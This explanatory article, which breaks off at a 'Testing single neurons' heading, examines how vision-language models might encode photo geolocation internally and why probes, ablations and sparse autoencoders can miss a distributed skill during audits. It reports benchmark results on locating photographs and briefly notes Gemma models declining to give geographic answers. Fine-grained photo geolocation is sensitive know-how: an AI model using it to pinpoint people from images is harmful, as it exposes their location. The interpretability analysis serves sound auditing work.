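# Skills in Neural Networks That No Single Neuron or Direction Carries: How to Test for Them and What Audits Miss

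## The terms, and how well models can place a photograph

Vision-language models are neural networks that take images and text as input and produce text. Many of them can geolocate a photograph, which means estimating from the picture alone where it was taken. Given a photograph of a street corner with no famous building in view, a strong model sometimes names the right neighbourhood. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how networks compute their outputs, try to find which part of the network carries a skill like this. But they may find no single unit that responds to the neighbourhood, and no single combination of units that gives the position.

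Researchers have measured many times how well models can place a photograph, down to the street, but it is still conjecture that no single part of the network carries this skill. No study has shown this directly for neighbourhood-level geolocation, and the published attempts to read location from inside a network measure position only coarsely. The question matters beyond photographs because, if a precise skill can exist while every part looks uninformative on its own, an inspection that finds nothing is weak evidence that the skill is absent.

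### Neurons, directions and curves

Most vision-language models are transformers, which split their input into tokens (fragments of words or small patches of an image) and pass them through a stack of layers. An activation vector is the list of numbers a layer produces while processing one input. A transformer layer produces one for each token, often several thousand numbers long, so researchers have to state which token's vector they studied.

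Each layer contains a block called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. A neuron is one hidden unit in that block, and it outputs a single number for each input. A neuron for Tokyo, if there were one, would output a high number for photographs of Tokyo and a number near zero for everything else.

A direction is a fixed weighted sum of the numbers in an activation vector. If a toy layer holds the numbers (2, 1, 4) and the weights are (0.5, −1, 0.25), the direction's value is 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1. If that value rose steadily from west to east over thousands of photographs, the direction would encode longitude, even if none of the three numbers tracked longitude alone.

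A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few directions. One direction for latitude and one for longitude give a flat, two-dimensional subspace, much like a map. A feature manifold is a curved, low-dimensional shape along which activations move as one concept varies. A curve may suit longitude well because longitude wraps around. At the equator, 179° east and 179° west are only about 220 km apart, but they fall at opposite ends of a straight scale. A network that arranged longitudes in a ring would place these two close together.

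A skill is localized when one neuron or direction carries it, so that the skill can be read or changed by reading or changing that neuron or direction. It is distributed when many neurons or directions carry it jointly and none is enough alone. Longitude in the toy example is localized by this definition, even though its direction draws on three numbers, because a single weighted sum recovers it.

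The linear representation hypothesis is the view that networks represent concepts as directions that add up. An activation vector h is then roughly a sum, h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where each d is a fixed list of numbers for one concept and each a is that concept's strength in the input. For a photograph of a wet street in Lisbon, the sum would include some "rain", some "street" and some "Portugal". If the hypothesis holds for a concept, the right weighted sum of h's entries recovers its strength, and adding more of its direction adds more of the concept while leaving the others roughly unchanged. Many searches therefore look for directions. The hypothesis may well hold for "rain" but fail for position in the same network.

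In superposition, a layer stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose a layer has only two neurons and stores three concepts, A, B and C, as directions of length 1 set 120 degrees apart. The overlap between any two is −½, so a reading of A returns a_A − ½a_B − ½a_C, where each a is the strength of that concept. When only A is present, the reading is right. When only B is present, the reading for A is negative, and the network can discard negative readings. When A and B both appear at full strength, the reading for A is half what it should be. Superposition therefore suits concepts that seldom occur together. It also works far better in large layers, where many directions can be almost perpendicular. These concepts are hard to find by inspecting neurons one by one, because each neuron takes part in many concepts and none looks dedicated to any of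 them.

One of the usual tools for a search is the linear probe, a linear model trained to predict a quantity from activation vectors. A researcher might record the activations for 10,000 photographs of known longitude, fit the probe on most of them and test it on the rest. The usual score is R², the share of the quantity's variance that the probe predicts; 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the mean. A high R² can still leave large errors in longitude. If the longitudes in a collection have a standard deviation of 70 degrees, a probe with an R² of 0.99 has a typical error of 7 degrees, which is more than 600 km at the latitude of Tokyo.

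A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A latent is one entry in that dictionary. For example, one latent might be active mainly on Japanese street scenes. Ablation means switching off part of a network, for instance by setting a neuron's output to zero, to see how the network's behaviour changes. Steering means changing an activation vector while the network runs in order to change the output, for instance by adding a multiple of a longitude direction to push the model's guesses eastward. An audit is an examination of a model to establish what it can do or is disposed to do, and it may combine these methods with ordinary questioning.

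### Readable, used, needed

If a probe recovers longitude from a middle layer, then longitude is readable there, but later layers may not use it. The script on shop signs, the side of the road people drive on and the species of tree all vary with longitude. A network that records these features to caption pictures will let a probe predict longitude even if no later step combines them into a position.

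To show that the network uses the quantity, a researcher has to change it and see whether the answer changes. If shifting the activation vector along the longitude direction moves the guess from Lisbon towards Valencia, the direction affects the output. The skill may not need that direction, however, because the network may have another route to the answer, such as a direct association between a style of tiled façade and Lisbon. It would then still answer correctly after the researcher removed the longitude direction. To show that the skill needs the direction, the researcher has to show that removing it eliminates the skill without broadly damaging the model, since a model too damaged to write a sentence will also fail at geolocation. Audits go wrong when they treat a good probe score as evidence of where a skill resides, or a harmless ablation as proof that the part played no role.

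It also matters whether researchers are looking for a quantity such as longitude, a single answer such as Shibuya (a district of Tokyo), or the skill of placing any photograph. A neuron that responds to Shibuya carries one answer among many thousands, and removing it might stop the model from identifying Shibuya but not Lisbon. A longitude direction covers the whole world but may be little help within one city, because Shibuya and Ikebukuro, another Tokyo district about 8 km to the north, differ by only a hundredth of a degree of longitude. The skill involves reading signs, recognising poles and vegetation, recalling where they occur, weighing these clues against each other and writing down a place. Different parts of the model may handle these steps, so a researcher could find a clean direction for longitude without finding where the skill is located.

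### How accurately models place photographs

In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models*. The researchers showed models 6,000 geotagged photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, spread across the continents, and measured the models' errors in kilometres. They allowed no image search, metadata or tools. They had no human scores on the same photographs, so as a stand-in they used results from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess the location of Google Street View scenes.

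| Model or group | Median error (km) | Within 1 km (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.0 | 23.7 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47.2 | 23.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 | 18.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 | 9.9 |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | 385 | 16.7 |
| GeoGuessr Champion players | 151 | – |
| GeoGuessr Master players | 174 | – |
| GeoGuessr Gold players | 1,714 | – |

The human rows are only a loose comparison, since the players saw different pictures and could pan and move around in them. The comparison between Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 is more useful. Their median errors are almost the same, but Kimi K3 placed 1.7 times as many photographs within a kilometre. Models can evidently be about equally good at finding the general region and still differ in how often they find the neighbourhood, so the right-hand column is the better guide for choosing a model to study the finer skill. Kimi K3's weights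 can also be downloaded, so people other than its developer can examine the internals of a model that places about one photograph in six to within a kilometre.

Two tests by journalists followed that autumn. *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (Postma and Ramalho, 2026), a test for the investigative group Bellingcat, used 52 unpublished photographs. Several models placed at least ten of them within 1 km, and the best placed more than half within 25 km. Anthropic's Opus and Fable and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, but no model came close to finding the exact spot reliably. *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), used ten photographs from ten countries. ChatGPT running GPT-6 had a median error of 0.39 km and placed six of them within 1 km. The sample was very small, and the journalists ran the test once, with web search available.

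Both teams also used the GeoGuessr points formula, and both warned that it gives nearly the same score to a guess 500 metres off as to one 5 km off. A GeoGuessr points total therefore cannot establish that a model can place a photograph in the right neighbourhood. In the Chinese test, the commercial service GeoSeer came first on points, although ChatGPT was more precise on most pictures.

The best models are nearly as good as the best people at naming the country where a photograph was taken. Georgia Tech publicised a comparison in which the top model scored 90 percent and leading GeoGuessr players, including the reigning world champion, Radu Casapu, scored 96 percent. The underlying study, *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026), covers 500 Street View scenes. Its three experts scored 90.0, 96.7 and 97.3 percent, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 91.2 percent. The four small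 open-weights models in the study scored between 58 and 69 percent. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Fail?* (Bharadwaj, Vashist and colleagues, 2026) found similar country-level accuracy in nine open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the size whose internals outside researchers can most easily study. The best results on its three collections were 74.8, 65.8 and 46.5 percent.

Even a country score depends heavily on which pictures are used. In *Where on Earth?*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025) built EarthWhere, a benchmark of 810 images, and 500 of them test whether a model can pick the right country. They filtered out scenes with flags or telltale lettering and offered four options, with the wrong ones mostly neighbouring countries. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached 91.2 percent in the Georgia Tech study, scored 68.4 percent here, where random guessing would give 25 percent.

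Scores for cities and streets vary even more. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on four datasets. The best averages were 77.5 percent for the country and 41.3 percent for the city, both from OpenAI's o3. GPT-4.1 placed 61 percent of photographs resembling social-media posts within 1 km, compared with 23.2 and 19.1 percent on two general Flickr collections. On a worldwide sample of ordinary street scenes, it placed only 11.6 percent within 100 km. Scores on the 310 street-level items in EarthWhere also vary by source. With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 65.6 percent of the items from YouTube within 1 km, but only 6.4 percent of those from the Chinese video site Bilibili. The YouTube items lean towards Europe and America and the Bilibili items towards China,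 and Qian and colleagues attribute the gap to regional bias in the models. The Bilibili percentages move in steps that imply about 47 photographs, so 6.4 percent is three correct answers. The gap is too large to be chance, but the 6.4 percent figure is imprecise.

### What to hold fixed before looking inside

These scores measure how whole systems perform under particular conditions. To search for the skill inside the network, researchers have to reproduce it under conditions where the network itself produces the answer.

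Web search is the easiest factor to control. In the test by 澎湃新闻, ChatGPT noticed a pier in a seaside photograph from Chile, then searched and found a 2023 government decree that mentions the pier, promenade and boathouse at Bahía Porvenir. The decisive fact was in the decree, so no probe of the model could have found it. Search does not always help this much. On the YouTube items in EarthWhere, Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 58.1 percent within 1 km with search off and 65.6 percent with it on, while GPT-4o lost 13.2 percent on the country task when it could search. In an earlier study, *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities* (Jay, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), tools cut models' distance errors by up to 30.6 percent. Models therefore keep much of the skill without search, but an auditor needs a score measured with the same search setting used when the activations were recorded.

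Written reasoning is harder to deal with because a skill that uses it can be spread over several passes through the network. A language model produces one token per pass through its layers, and each new token joins the input to the next pass. A model that writes "Portuguese signs and black-and-white mosaic paving, so Lisbon or Rio" has put an intermediate result into text, which later passes take as input just as they do a user's prompt. A researcher who records activations at the image, before the first written word, may find no trace of the neighbourhood because the model has not yet worked it out.

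Most of the high scores leave this open. In Anthropic's test, at least some models reasoned before answering. Opus 5 reasoned its way to Melbourne for a pub called the Stags Head, which Mythos 5 correctly placed in Cape Town. Grainge and colleagues requested an answer format that puts the rationale before the coordinates. Qian and colleagues found that, with search on, raising reasoning effort from low to medium improved street-level answer scores by a relative 14.0 percent on the Bilibili items and 5.9 percent on the YouTube items. High effort brought no further improvement.

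*Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation* (Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that models can do without written steps. It tested models on 100 private photographs. One prompt required a bare answer in the order place, city, region, country, so a model could not start by writing the country and then narrow down to the street. Gemini 3 Pro gave the exact location for 66 percent of the photographs with this prompt, and for 63 percent when it wrote out its steps. Gemini models can reason out of the user's sight, and the test did not control for that. The two Llama 4 models have no hidden reasoning, and they also did slightly better with the bare answer. Scout scored 27 percent against 22, and Maverick 27 against 24. So some of the skill does seem to be quick recognition. But "exact" in this study could mean the right city, which is much coarser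 than a neighbourhood.

A model's stated reasons also don't show how it reached its answer. Talreja and colleagues compared models' explanations with those of the GeoGuessr experts and found that the models tended to state a conclusion first and then rationalise it. Some explanations described road signs that were not in the picture. Others cited a check on Google Maps, though the models had no tools. James Hays, a co-author, believes that models recognise the country implicitly, for many reasons at once, and then look for evidence to support it. His account fits a distributed skill, but it is an inference from text, and a single direction for "Italy" would produce the same behaviour.

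A model can place a photograph by recognising a famous landmark or reading text, which can look like general skill. GPT-4.1 reached 61 percent on social-media-like images, about 85 percent of which contain text. A regression in *From Pixels to Places* (2025) linked success mainly to urban, outdoor, street-level scenes and identifiable landmarks. *HoloGeo* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model depends on a landmark by showing it the full picture, the picture with the landmark masked, and the landmark alone. The model's response to the landmark alone gives the suggested place, such as Paris for the replica Eiffel Tower in Las Vegas. "Bias intensity" is the log probability of the suggested place given the full picture, minus its log probability given the masked one. If the model gives Paris a probability of 0.8 with the tower visible and 0.1 with it hidden, the intensity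 is ln 8, or about 2.1. "Bias harmfulness" is how far the landmark shifts the model's log odds away from the true place and towards the suggested one.

Zhou and colleagues then collected 3,000 pictures on which both measures are high, and most existing models named the right city for fewer than 20 percent of them. That figure does not show how often landmarks mislead models in ordinary use, because the pictures were chosen to be misleading. The masking procedure is more useful for an audit. If accuracy falls sharply once the landmark is gone, an auditor would look for a store of landmarks inside the model, and one neuron or latent per landmark might be enough to explain the result.

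A model may also have seen the photograph, or its caption, during training. Qian and colleagues took their street-level items from public videos that reveal the location, so both memory and web search could supply the answer. Postma and Ramalho, and Di Gisi and colleagues, avoided this problem by using unpublished photographs. Anthropic repeated its test with pictures from after the models' training cutoff and got a similar distribution of results, so plain recall is an unlikely explanation for its scores. The same worry applies to probes. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) dropped the images whose captions contained coordinates or a country name, about 17,600 out of 200,000, and reran its linear probes. Exact memory of captions did not account for the advantage of models trained with text, and the probes improved on street scenes.

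Finally, a model can score low because it refuses to answer. Grainge and colleagues report that Gemma 3 12B placed 0 percent of photographs within 1 km and 29.5 percent in the right country, and that Gemma models consistently failed to give direct geographic predictions. In the Georgia Tech study, the same model named the right country for 64.0 percent of scenes. The two studies used different pictures, but much of the gap probably reflects whether the model answered at all. An auditor who treated the lower score as a measure of skill would conclude that the model had little, and might never examine its internals.

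## The forms an encoding can take, and why precision tends to spread it

Before searching a network for a position, a tester has to decide how the network might encode it. Even with web search off and no written reasoning, the encoding could take at least six forms. A search designed for one form can miss another completely.

### Six forms

The simplest form an encoding could take is a single neuron, which might output a number proportional to longitude or respond only to Shibuya. Neuroscientists call the second arrangement local coding and nickname such cells "grandmother neurons", after an imagined cell that responds only to one's grandmother. Introductory texts often describe artificial neurons this way. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025), which proposes a way to measure whether activations line up with individual neurons, says it is unclear whether trained networks have this structure.

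A network could instead encode position along two directions, one for latitude and one for longitude. Paul Smolensky set out the underlying idea in Rumelhart and McClelland's edited collection (1986). He described concepts as patterns of activity across many units and proposed that a change of axes could make the patterns readable.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a network that receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and reports whether both are 1. Its first layer has two neurons and rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, so the neurons hold 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂. The network answers yes if these add up to more than 1.8, and it is always right. To test whether the first neuron stores x₁, a researcher can run the network on (0, 1) but replace that neuron's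 value with its value from (1, 1). If the neuron stored x₁, the answer would change to yes. The sum is only 1.54, so the answer stays no, which correctly shows that the neuron does not store x₁ by itself. Rotating the axes back by 20 degrees gives two directions that hold x₁ and x₂ exactly, and the same swap along the first direction changes the answer to yes.

The most serious alternative to a distributed account is that every place has its own direction. Shibuya would have one, Ikebukuro another, and the model would answer with the place whose direction has the highest value. A researcher could then find, read, amplify and remove the Shibuya direction. Each answer would be localized, even though no single direction would carry the general skill of locating photographs. Finding no direction for longitude does not rule this form out.

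A transformer scores each token in its vocabulary with a weighted sum of the entries in the final activation vector, so any place whose name is a single token necessarily has its own direction at the end of the network. A "Lisbon" direction is therefore expected in the last layer, but finding one halfway through the network would be a discovery.

An encoding can also be a feature manifold. The ring of longitudes takes up two directions, one for the cosine of the longitude and one for its sine. Neither is enough alone, since the cosine, for example, is the same at 30° east and 30° west. A linear probe for longitude does badly even when the ring holds every longitude exactly. If the photographs are spread evenly around the globe, its best possible R² is 6/π², or about 61 percent. A linear probe for the sine and cosine would score 100 percent on the same activations.

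In a combination code, each of several groups of units encodes a property shared by many scattered places, and only the groups together identify a single place. Similarly, a clock's minute hand gives the same reading 24 times a day, so you can learn very little about the time from it without the hour hand.

Finally, the skill might consist of many small rules spread over the layers. For example, traffic on the left makes Japan more likely, and a certain kind of kerb makes Tokyo more likely within Japan. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) describes a memory that works through "microinferences" of this sort, with the connections between units acting as the rules. Each connection helps to store many patterns, so no particular memory is stored in one place.

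Each rule might matter little on its own. The world has about 149 million square kilometres of land. Suppose each rule independently multiplies the odds of the right square kilometre by four. Fourteen rules then make that square kilometre likelier than not, since 4¹⁴ is about 268 million. With twenty rules the odds are about 7,400 to 1 in its favour, and deleting any one leaves them at about 1,800 to 1.

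A network can mix these forms. Small rules in the early layers might feed a curved encoding in the middle layers, which then becomes one direction per token at the output. Hinton and his co-authors point out that a distributed code can sit inside a localized module, and describe their representations as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". A tester could therefore establish that position is present in, say, layers 20 to 25 and still find no unit there that stands for any place.

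### How much precision a position takes

A bit is the information in one answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Picking one of about 195 equally likely countries takes log₂ 195, or 7.6 bits. Picking one of Earth's 149 million square kilometres of land takes about 27 bits. So most of the information in a neighbourhood-level answer is about where the place is within its country.

If two coordinate directions carry all of it, each has to supply about 13.6 bits. Information theory limits how much a single noisy reading can supply. For a signal with Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise, the limit is

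½ · log₂(1 + SNR) bits,

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the variance of the signal divided by the variance of the noise. Setting this equal to 13.6 gives an SNR of about 150 million, which means that the noise has to be about 12,000 times smaller than the spread of the signal. "Noise" here covers everything else that shifts the reading, including rounding and any overlap with the directions for "rain" or "street".

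Probe scores that sound excellent fall far short of this. An R² of 0.99 corresponds to an SNR of 99, or about 3.3 bits. Two coordinates read that accurately supply 6.6 bits together, too few to identify a country.

A single neuron has an even stricter limit. Many models run in bfloat16, a number format that keeps eight significant binary digits, so one neuron's output could not hold an evenly spaced coordinate to 13.6 bits even if the signal had no noise. In a footnote to their 1986 chapter, Hinton and colleagues warn theorists against giving units arbitrary precision, since one activity level could then hold an infinite amount of information. Rounding affects a direction less because a direction adds up thousands of numbers whose rounding errors partly cancel.

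Photographs cluster in cities, which lowers the requirement. If every photograph came from the most built-up 1 percent of land, evenly spread within it, locating one to within a square kilometre would take 20.5 bits, and the SNR would fall to about 1.5 million per coordinate. But a network benefits only if its scale is stretched where photographs are dense. A direction proportional to longitude has to give the empty Pacific as much room per degree as western Europe. A stretched scale would use its range better, but a researcher probing for ordinary longitude would measure a lower R².

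Real models are also much less precise than one square kilometre on most photographs. The best model in Anthropic's test had a median error of 37 km. A circle with that radius covers about 4,300 square kilometres, so an answer that precise requires about 15 bits and an SNR of about 35,000 per coordinate. The model's answers that were within a kilometre of the true location required about ten bits more.

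Spreading the information over more directions greatly reduces the signal variance needed. A direction whose signal is only as strong as its noise has an SNR of 1 and can carry half a bit. In the ideal case, 54 such directions carry 27 bits with a total signal variance 54 times the noise variance in one direction. Carrying the same 27 bits in two coordinate directions would take about 300 million times that noise variance. Practical codes don't reach the ideal, but the difference between the two totals is so large that this hardly matters, and an activation vector several thousand numbers long has room for 54 weak directions. This is the main reason to expect precise quantities to be spread over many directions.

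This doesn't prove that they do, because a model that writes "Japan", then "Tokyo", then "Shibuya" never needs to hold all 27 bits in one activation vector. The vectors for different patches of the image could also hold a few clues each.

Even without noise, coordinate directions also have trouble representing two candidate places at once. If a model is undecided between Lisbon and Rio de Janeiro and gives their latitudes and longitudes equal weight, the readings average to roughly 8° north and 26° west, in the Atlantic. With one direction per place, both candidates can be active at the same time.

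### Many vague units

Neuroscientists have long studied a way to get a precise reading from imprecise parts. In population coding, many units respond broadly to a quantity, each with its own noise, and the group fixes the value far better than any member can. Suppose each unit's output changes by s for every kilometre of movement, and has independent noise with standard deviation σ. The best estimate from N units then has a typical error of about

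σ / (s√N).

If each unit alone locates a photograph to within 1,000 km, ten thousand units together locate it to within 10 km, and a million to within 1 km. A researcher who examined the ten thousand units one at a time would find that each locates the photograph poorly.

Shared noise can limit how much adding units reduces the error. If every unit's activation rises from west to east and 1 percent of the noise variance is shared by all the units, the error never falls below 100 km, however many units there are. A misleading clue in the photograph, such as a Portuguese sign in Macau, would be shared noise of this kind.

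Hinton and his co-authors analyse a version with units that are either on or off, which they call coarse coding. In their setup, n circular zones of radius r are scattered at random over a map, and each zone has a unit that is on when the encoded point lies inside it. As the point moves along a line, the pattern of active units changes each time it crosses the edge of a zone. The number of distinct patterns along the line measures accuracy. It grows in proportion to n · r on a map, and to n · r^(k−1) in a space with k dimensions. If the zones are small, non-overlapping tiles with one unit each, accuracy grows only as the kth root of n. On a map, quadrupling the number of units makes the overlapping zones four times as accurate, but the tiles only twice as accurate.

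The formula also implies that larger zones give better accuracy in two or more dimensions. Doubling the radius doubles the accuracy on a map and multiplies it by 32 in a six-dimensional space, but gains nothing in one dimension. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto give a simple case. To distinguish 900 small squares, one could use 900 units, or three staggered grids of 100 large squares, with one unit per large square and each large square nine times the area of a small one. The three large squares that contain a point overlap in a single small square, so 300 units are enough.

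Rarely active units are also a poor use of hardware. An on-off unit that is active half the time conveys one bit on average, while a Shibuya unit that is active for one photograph in ten thousand conveys about 0.0015 bits. Distributed codes also generalize more easily. For example, suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. If gorillas have a similar activity pattern, the change in the connections automatically makes the network more likely to treat gorillas as liking onions too. A network with similar patterns for Lisbon and Porto could likewise apply what it learned about tiled façades in one city to the other, whereas separate units for the two cities would not allow this.

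Coarse coding breaks down when several points are present at once and lie closer together than the width of a zone. It works best when the right output for a point is close to the average of the right outputs for neighbouring points. This is true of a point's country almost everywhere except near borders, but not of its neighbourhood name, because those names change abruptly from one neighbourhood to the next. A network that used a coarse code for position would probably still need a further step to turn the position into a name.

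A tester can read these codes using directions. Adding up the active zones, each weighted by the longitude of its centre, gives roughly the longitude of the point. A linear probe can therefore score highly on a population code even when a search through the neurons fails.

### A code that a coordinate probe cannot read

The linear probe also fails on some codes. For example, 15 units in blocks of 3, 5 and 7 can encode 105 positions along a line, numbered 0 to 104. In each block, exactly one unit is on, and it records the remainder when the position is divided by the block's size. Position 52 leaves remainders of 1, 2 and 3. No two of 3, 5 and 7 share a factor greater than 1, so the pattern repeats only after 3 × 5 × 7 = 105 steps, and each position has its own pattern.

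No unit looks like a position unit. Each unit in the block of 7 is on at 15 positions, scattered from one end of the line to the other. The best weighted sum of all 15 units does almost as badly, and the reason is easy to work out. The variance of the position is (105² − 1)/12, or about 918.7. Positions that leave a remainder of 0 on division by 3 average 51, those that leave 1 average 52, and those that leave 2 average 53. The variance of these averages is only 2/3. The same calculation gives 2 for the block of 5 and 4 for the block of 7. The three remainders are statistically independent, so a linear readout can add up these contributions and do no better:

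R² = (2/3 + 2 + 4) / 918.7 ≈ 0.7 percent.

The probe's typical error is 30.2 positions, compared with 30.3 for guessing the middle of the line every time.

The number of units does not explain this. The same three blocks could hold digits instead of remainders, with the block of 3 recording which third of the line the position is in, the block of 5 which fifth of that third, and the block of 7 the exact step within that fifth. If the digits are a, b and c, the position is the weighted sum 35a + 7b + c, so a linear probe recovers it perfectly. Without noise, all the codes below identify every position exactly.

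| Code for 105 positions | Numbers or units used | Best R² for a linear readout of position |
|---|---|---|
| One number proportional to position | 1 | 100% |
| One unit per position | 105 | 100% |
| Three digits | 15 | 100% |
| A ring | 2 | 61% |
| Three remainders | 15 | 0.7% |

In the digit code, the block of 3 alone gives an R² of 89 percent, and the blocks of 3 and 5 together give 99.6 percent. If a network stored country, city and neighbourhood like this, a longitude probe could get a very high score that would barely change if the neighbourhood were missing.

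A tester who looks for individual positions instead of a coordinate would get a different result from the remainder code. The three units that position 52 turns on sum to 3 at that position and to at most 2 everywhere else, so a threshold of 2.5 picks out position 52 without error. The same method works for the other 104 positions. The tester would therefore report one direction per position, although no unit is dedicated to any position. The near misses, where the sum is 2, would show that these directions are related. Position 52 has twelve of them, including 67, 73 and 87, which are 15, 21 and 35 steps away. Near misses would not recur at fixed distances if every position had its own unrelated direction.

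The remainder code also fails when two positions are active together. If a network holds 0 and 52 as rival candidates, two units are on in each block, and eight positions fit the pattern, six of them spurious. The pattern doesn't show which remainders belong together, which Hinton and his co-authors call the binding problem. They show why a weighted sum cannot always solve it. Suppose a unit should respond to the pairs (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) but not to the mixed pairs (x₁, y₂) and (x₂, y₁). The two right pairs contain the same four elements as the two mixed pairs, so the weighted sums of the right pairs add up to the same total as those of the mixed pairs. If both right pairs are above the unit's threshold, at least one mixed pair must be above it too.

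Removing parts of the code gives equally confusing results. Silencing the unit for remainder 3 in the block of 7 changes nothing at 90 of the 105 positions, because the unit was already off there. At the other 15, the whole block is now at zero, and a decoder that takes an empty block to mean "remainder 3" still gets every position right. A simpler decoder, which picks the position with the largest sum and guesses among ties, drops from 100 to 88 percent accuracy. Removing the entire block of 7 leaves only 15 patterns for 105 positions, so accuracy falls to one in seven. A researcher who silenced units one at a time might therefore conclude that none of them mattered. Removing only the block of 7 might suggest that the skill is located there, although removing the block of 5 cuts accuracy to one in five and removing the block of 3 cuts it to one in three.

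Codes with this structure can be robust as well as compact. In *High-resolution spatial memory requires grid-cell-like neural codes*, Cotteret, Kymn and colleagues (2025) simulated a network that has to hold a position in memory despite noise. They divided its neurons into blocks with exactly one active neuron in each. Every neuron responded at regularly spaced positions, with a different spacing for each block. They attribute the code's advantage to its path length, the total number of times units switch on or off as the position sweeps along the line. If each unit responds at only one position, it switches at most twice, so 15 units give a path length of at most 30. In the 3-5-7 code, six units switch at every step, for a total of 624. A longer path leaves room for more stable states at a safe distance from each other.

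With 4,096 neurons, the network held a position on a one-metre track to within about a millimetre, even though the researchers set a random 10 percent of the neurons to 0 or 1 at every time step and added noise to the connections that was as large as the connections themselves. They calculated those connections from a formula, so the result shows that such a code works, but not whether training would find it.

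### When theory predicts each form

Rats have neurons called grid cells that closely resemble the blocks in this example. Each grid cell responds at many positions, arranged in a hexagonal lattice, and the cells fall into a handful of modules, each with its own lattice. They help the rat keep track of its position from its own movements, which is called path integration. *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews two decades of theory about why brains would use such a code. N on-off units can represent at most N places if each place has its own unit, but up to 2^N if each place has its own combination. However, reading a combination requires a nonlinear step.

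Theorists study this trade-off by choosing a loss, which is a quantity to minimize, and working out which code minimizes it. According to Dorrell and Whittington, losses that reward linear readout keep falling as the optimizer pushes apart positions that are already easy to distinguish. These losses lead to units that each respond at one place, or to a single grid module if the code must also support path integration. In the nonlinear loss they favour, the penalty for confusing two positions shrinks as exp(−D²/2σ²), where D is the distance between their activity patterns and σ sets the scale. Once D is well above σ, increasing it further barely lowers the loss, so the optimizer improves the pairs that are still hard to distinguish. This leads to combination codes, with several grid modules if the code must support path integration and units with irregularly scattered peaks if it doesn't.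 When there are more neurons than positions, units that each respond at one place do best under either loss.

The theory may not carry over to vision-language models. It concerns codes for position alone, with activity that is never negative and has a fixed overall size. A language model's activation vectors hold a great deal besides position, and its last step is a linear readout, which favours the simpler codes. A vision-language model does have far fewer neurons in a layer than there are neighbourhoods in the world, its later layers are nonlinear, and it does not have to update its position as it moves. If the theory did apply, the model's middle layers would therefore hold units with irregular, scattered peaks, and a tester looking for periodic grids would find none.

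A layer also has more room for one direction per place than the grid-cell argument implies, because directions can overlap. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) calculates how many will fit. If each of m directions in a layer of d neurons is a random pattern of plus and minus signs, some choice of signs keeps every pairwise overlap below μ as long as d is at least about (4/μ²) · ln m. Giving each of Earth's 149 million square kilometres of land its own direction, with overlaps below 0.1, would take about 7,500 neurons, so a layer in a large model could hold them all.

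The number of features active at once, k, determines whether the network can read them. With overlaps below 0.1, five active features can shift a reading by at most half its full strength. A street photograph surely activates more than five. To keep the same limit with 50 active features, the overlaps must stay below 0.01, which by the same formula requires about 750,000 neurons. But this limit covers even the worst combination of features. On a typical input the overlaps partly cancel, so 50 active features in a layer of 7,500 neurons would shift a reading by only about 0.08 of its full strength.

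Garg and colleagues separate two claims that researchers often merge when they discuss the linear representation hypothesis: that the network stores features as directions that add up, and that a linear probe can read them back. Leaving out constant factors, storage with a nonlinear readout needs k · log(m/k) neurons. A linear readout needs at least (k²/log k) · log(m/k), and k² · log m is enough. For 50 active features (k) out of 149 million (m), that means about 750 neurons with a nonlinear readout and at least 9,500 with a linear one. Adding a threshold or a simple activation function to the linear probe doesn't change how the requirement grows. In a layer between these sizes, every place could have its own direction and linear probes would still make errors that a more powerful decoder could avoid.

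Their mathematics also shows that the direction for reading a feature can differ from the direction the network uses to store it, and in an extreme case the two are almost perpendicular. A researcher who finds a good probe for Shibuya and adds the probe's direction to the activations might see little effect, and could wrongly conclude that the network does not use that feature.

The next layer can't necessarily use 149 million directions separately, even though there is room for them. Each neuron in that layer computes one weighted sum of its input, so a layer with 20,000 neurons computes only 20,000 sums, far fewer than one per place. Garg and his co-authors infer that layers must do more than pick out individual features. A network would have to combine places into groups or read them over several layers, and either would bring it closer to a combination code.

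Researchers at Anthropic drew a related distinction in 2023. They argued that "distributed representation" covers two ideas, composition and superposition, which differ in how they generalize and in what a linear readout can compute. The remainder code is an example of composition, since each position shares its parts with others. A separate but overlapping direction for every square kilometre would be superposition. A tester who reports only that a skill is "distributed" leaves out which of the two the network uses, and each requires a different search.

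These results establish which codes are possible, or best under stated assumptions, but not which one a trained vision-language model uses for position. Even small networks trained only on navigation develop different codes. Dorrell and Whittington report that some developed square grids and others hexagonal ones, depending on details such as the activation function and the form of the output. In two of the studies they review, standard recurrent networks learned path integration and developed clear grid cells, but band-like units tuned to movement along one axis seemed to do the integration. These networks could still track their position without the grid cells.

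## Testing single neurons

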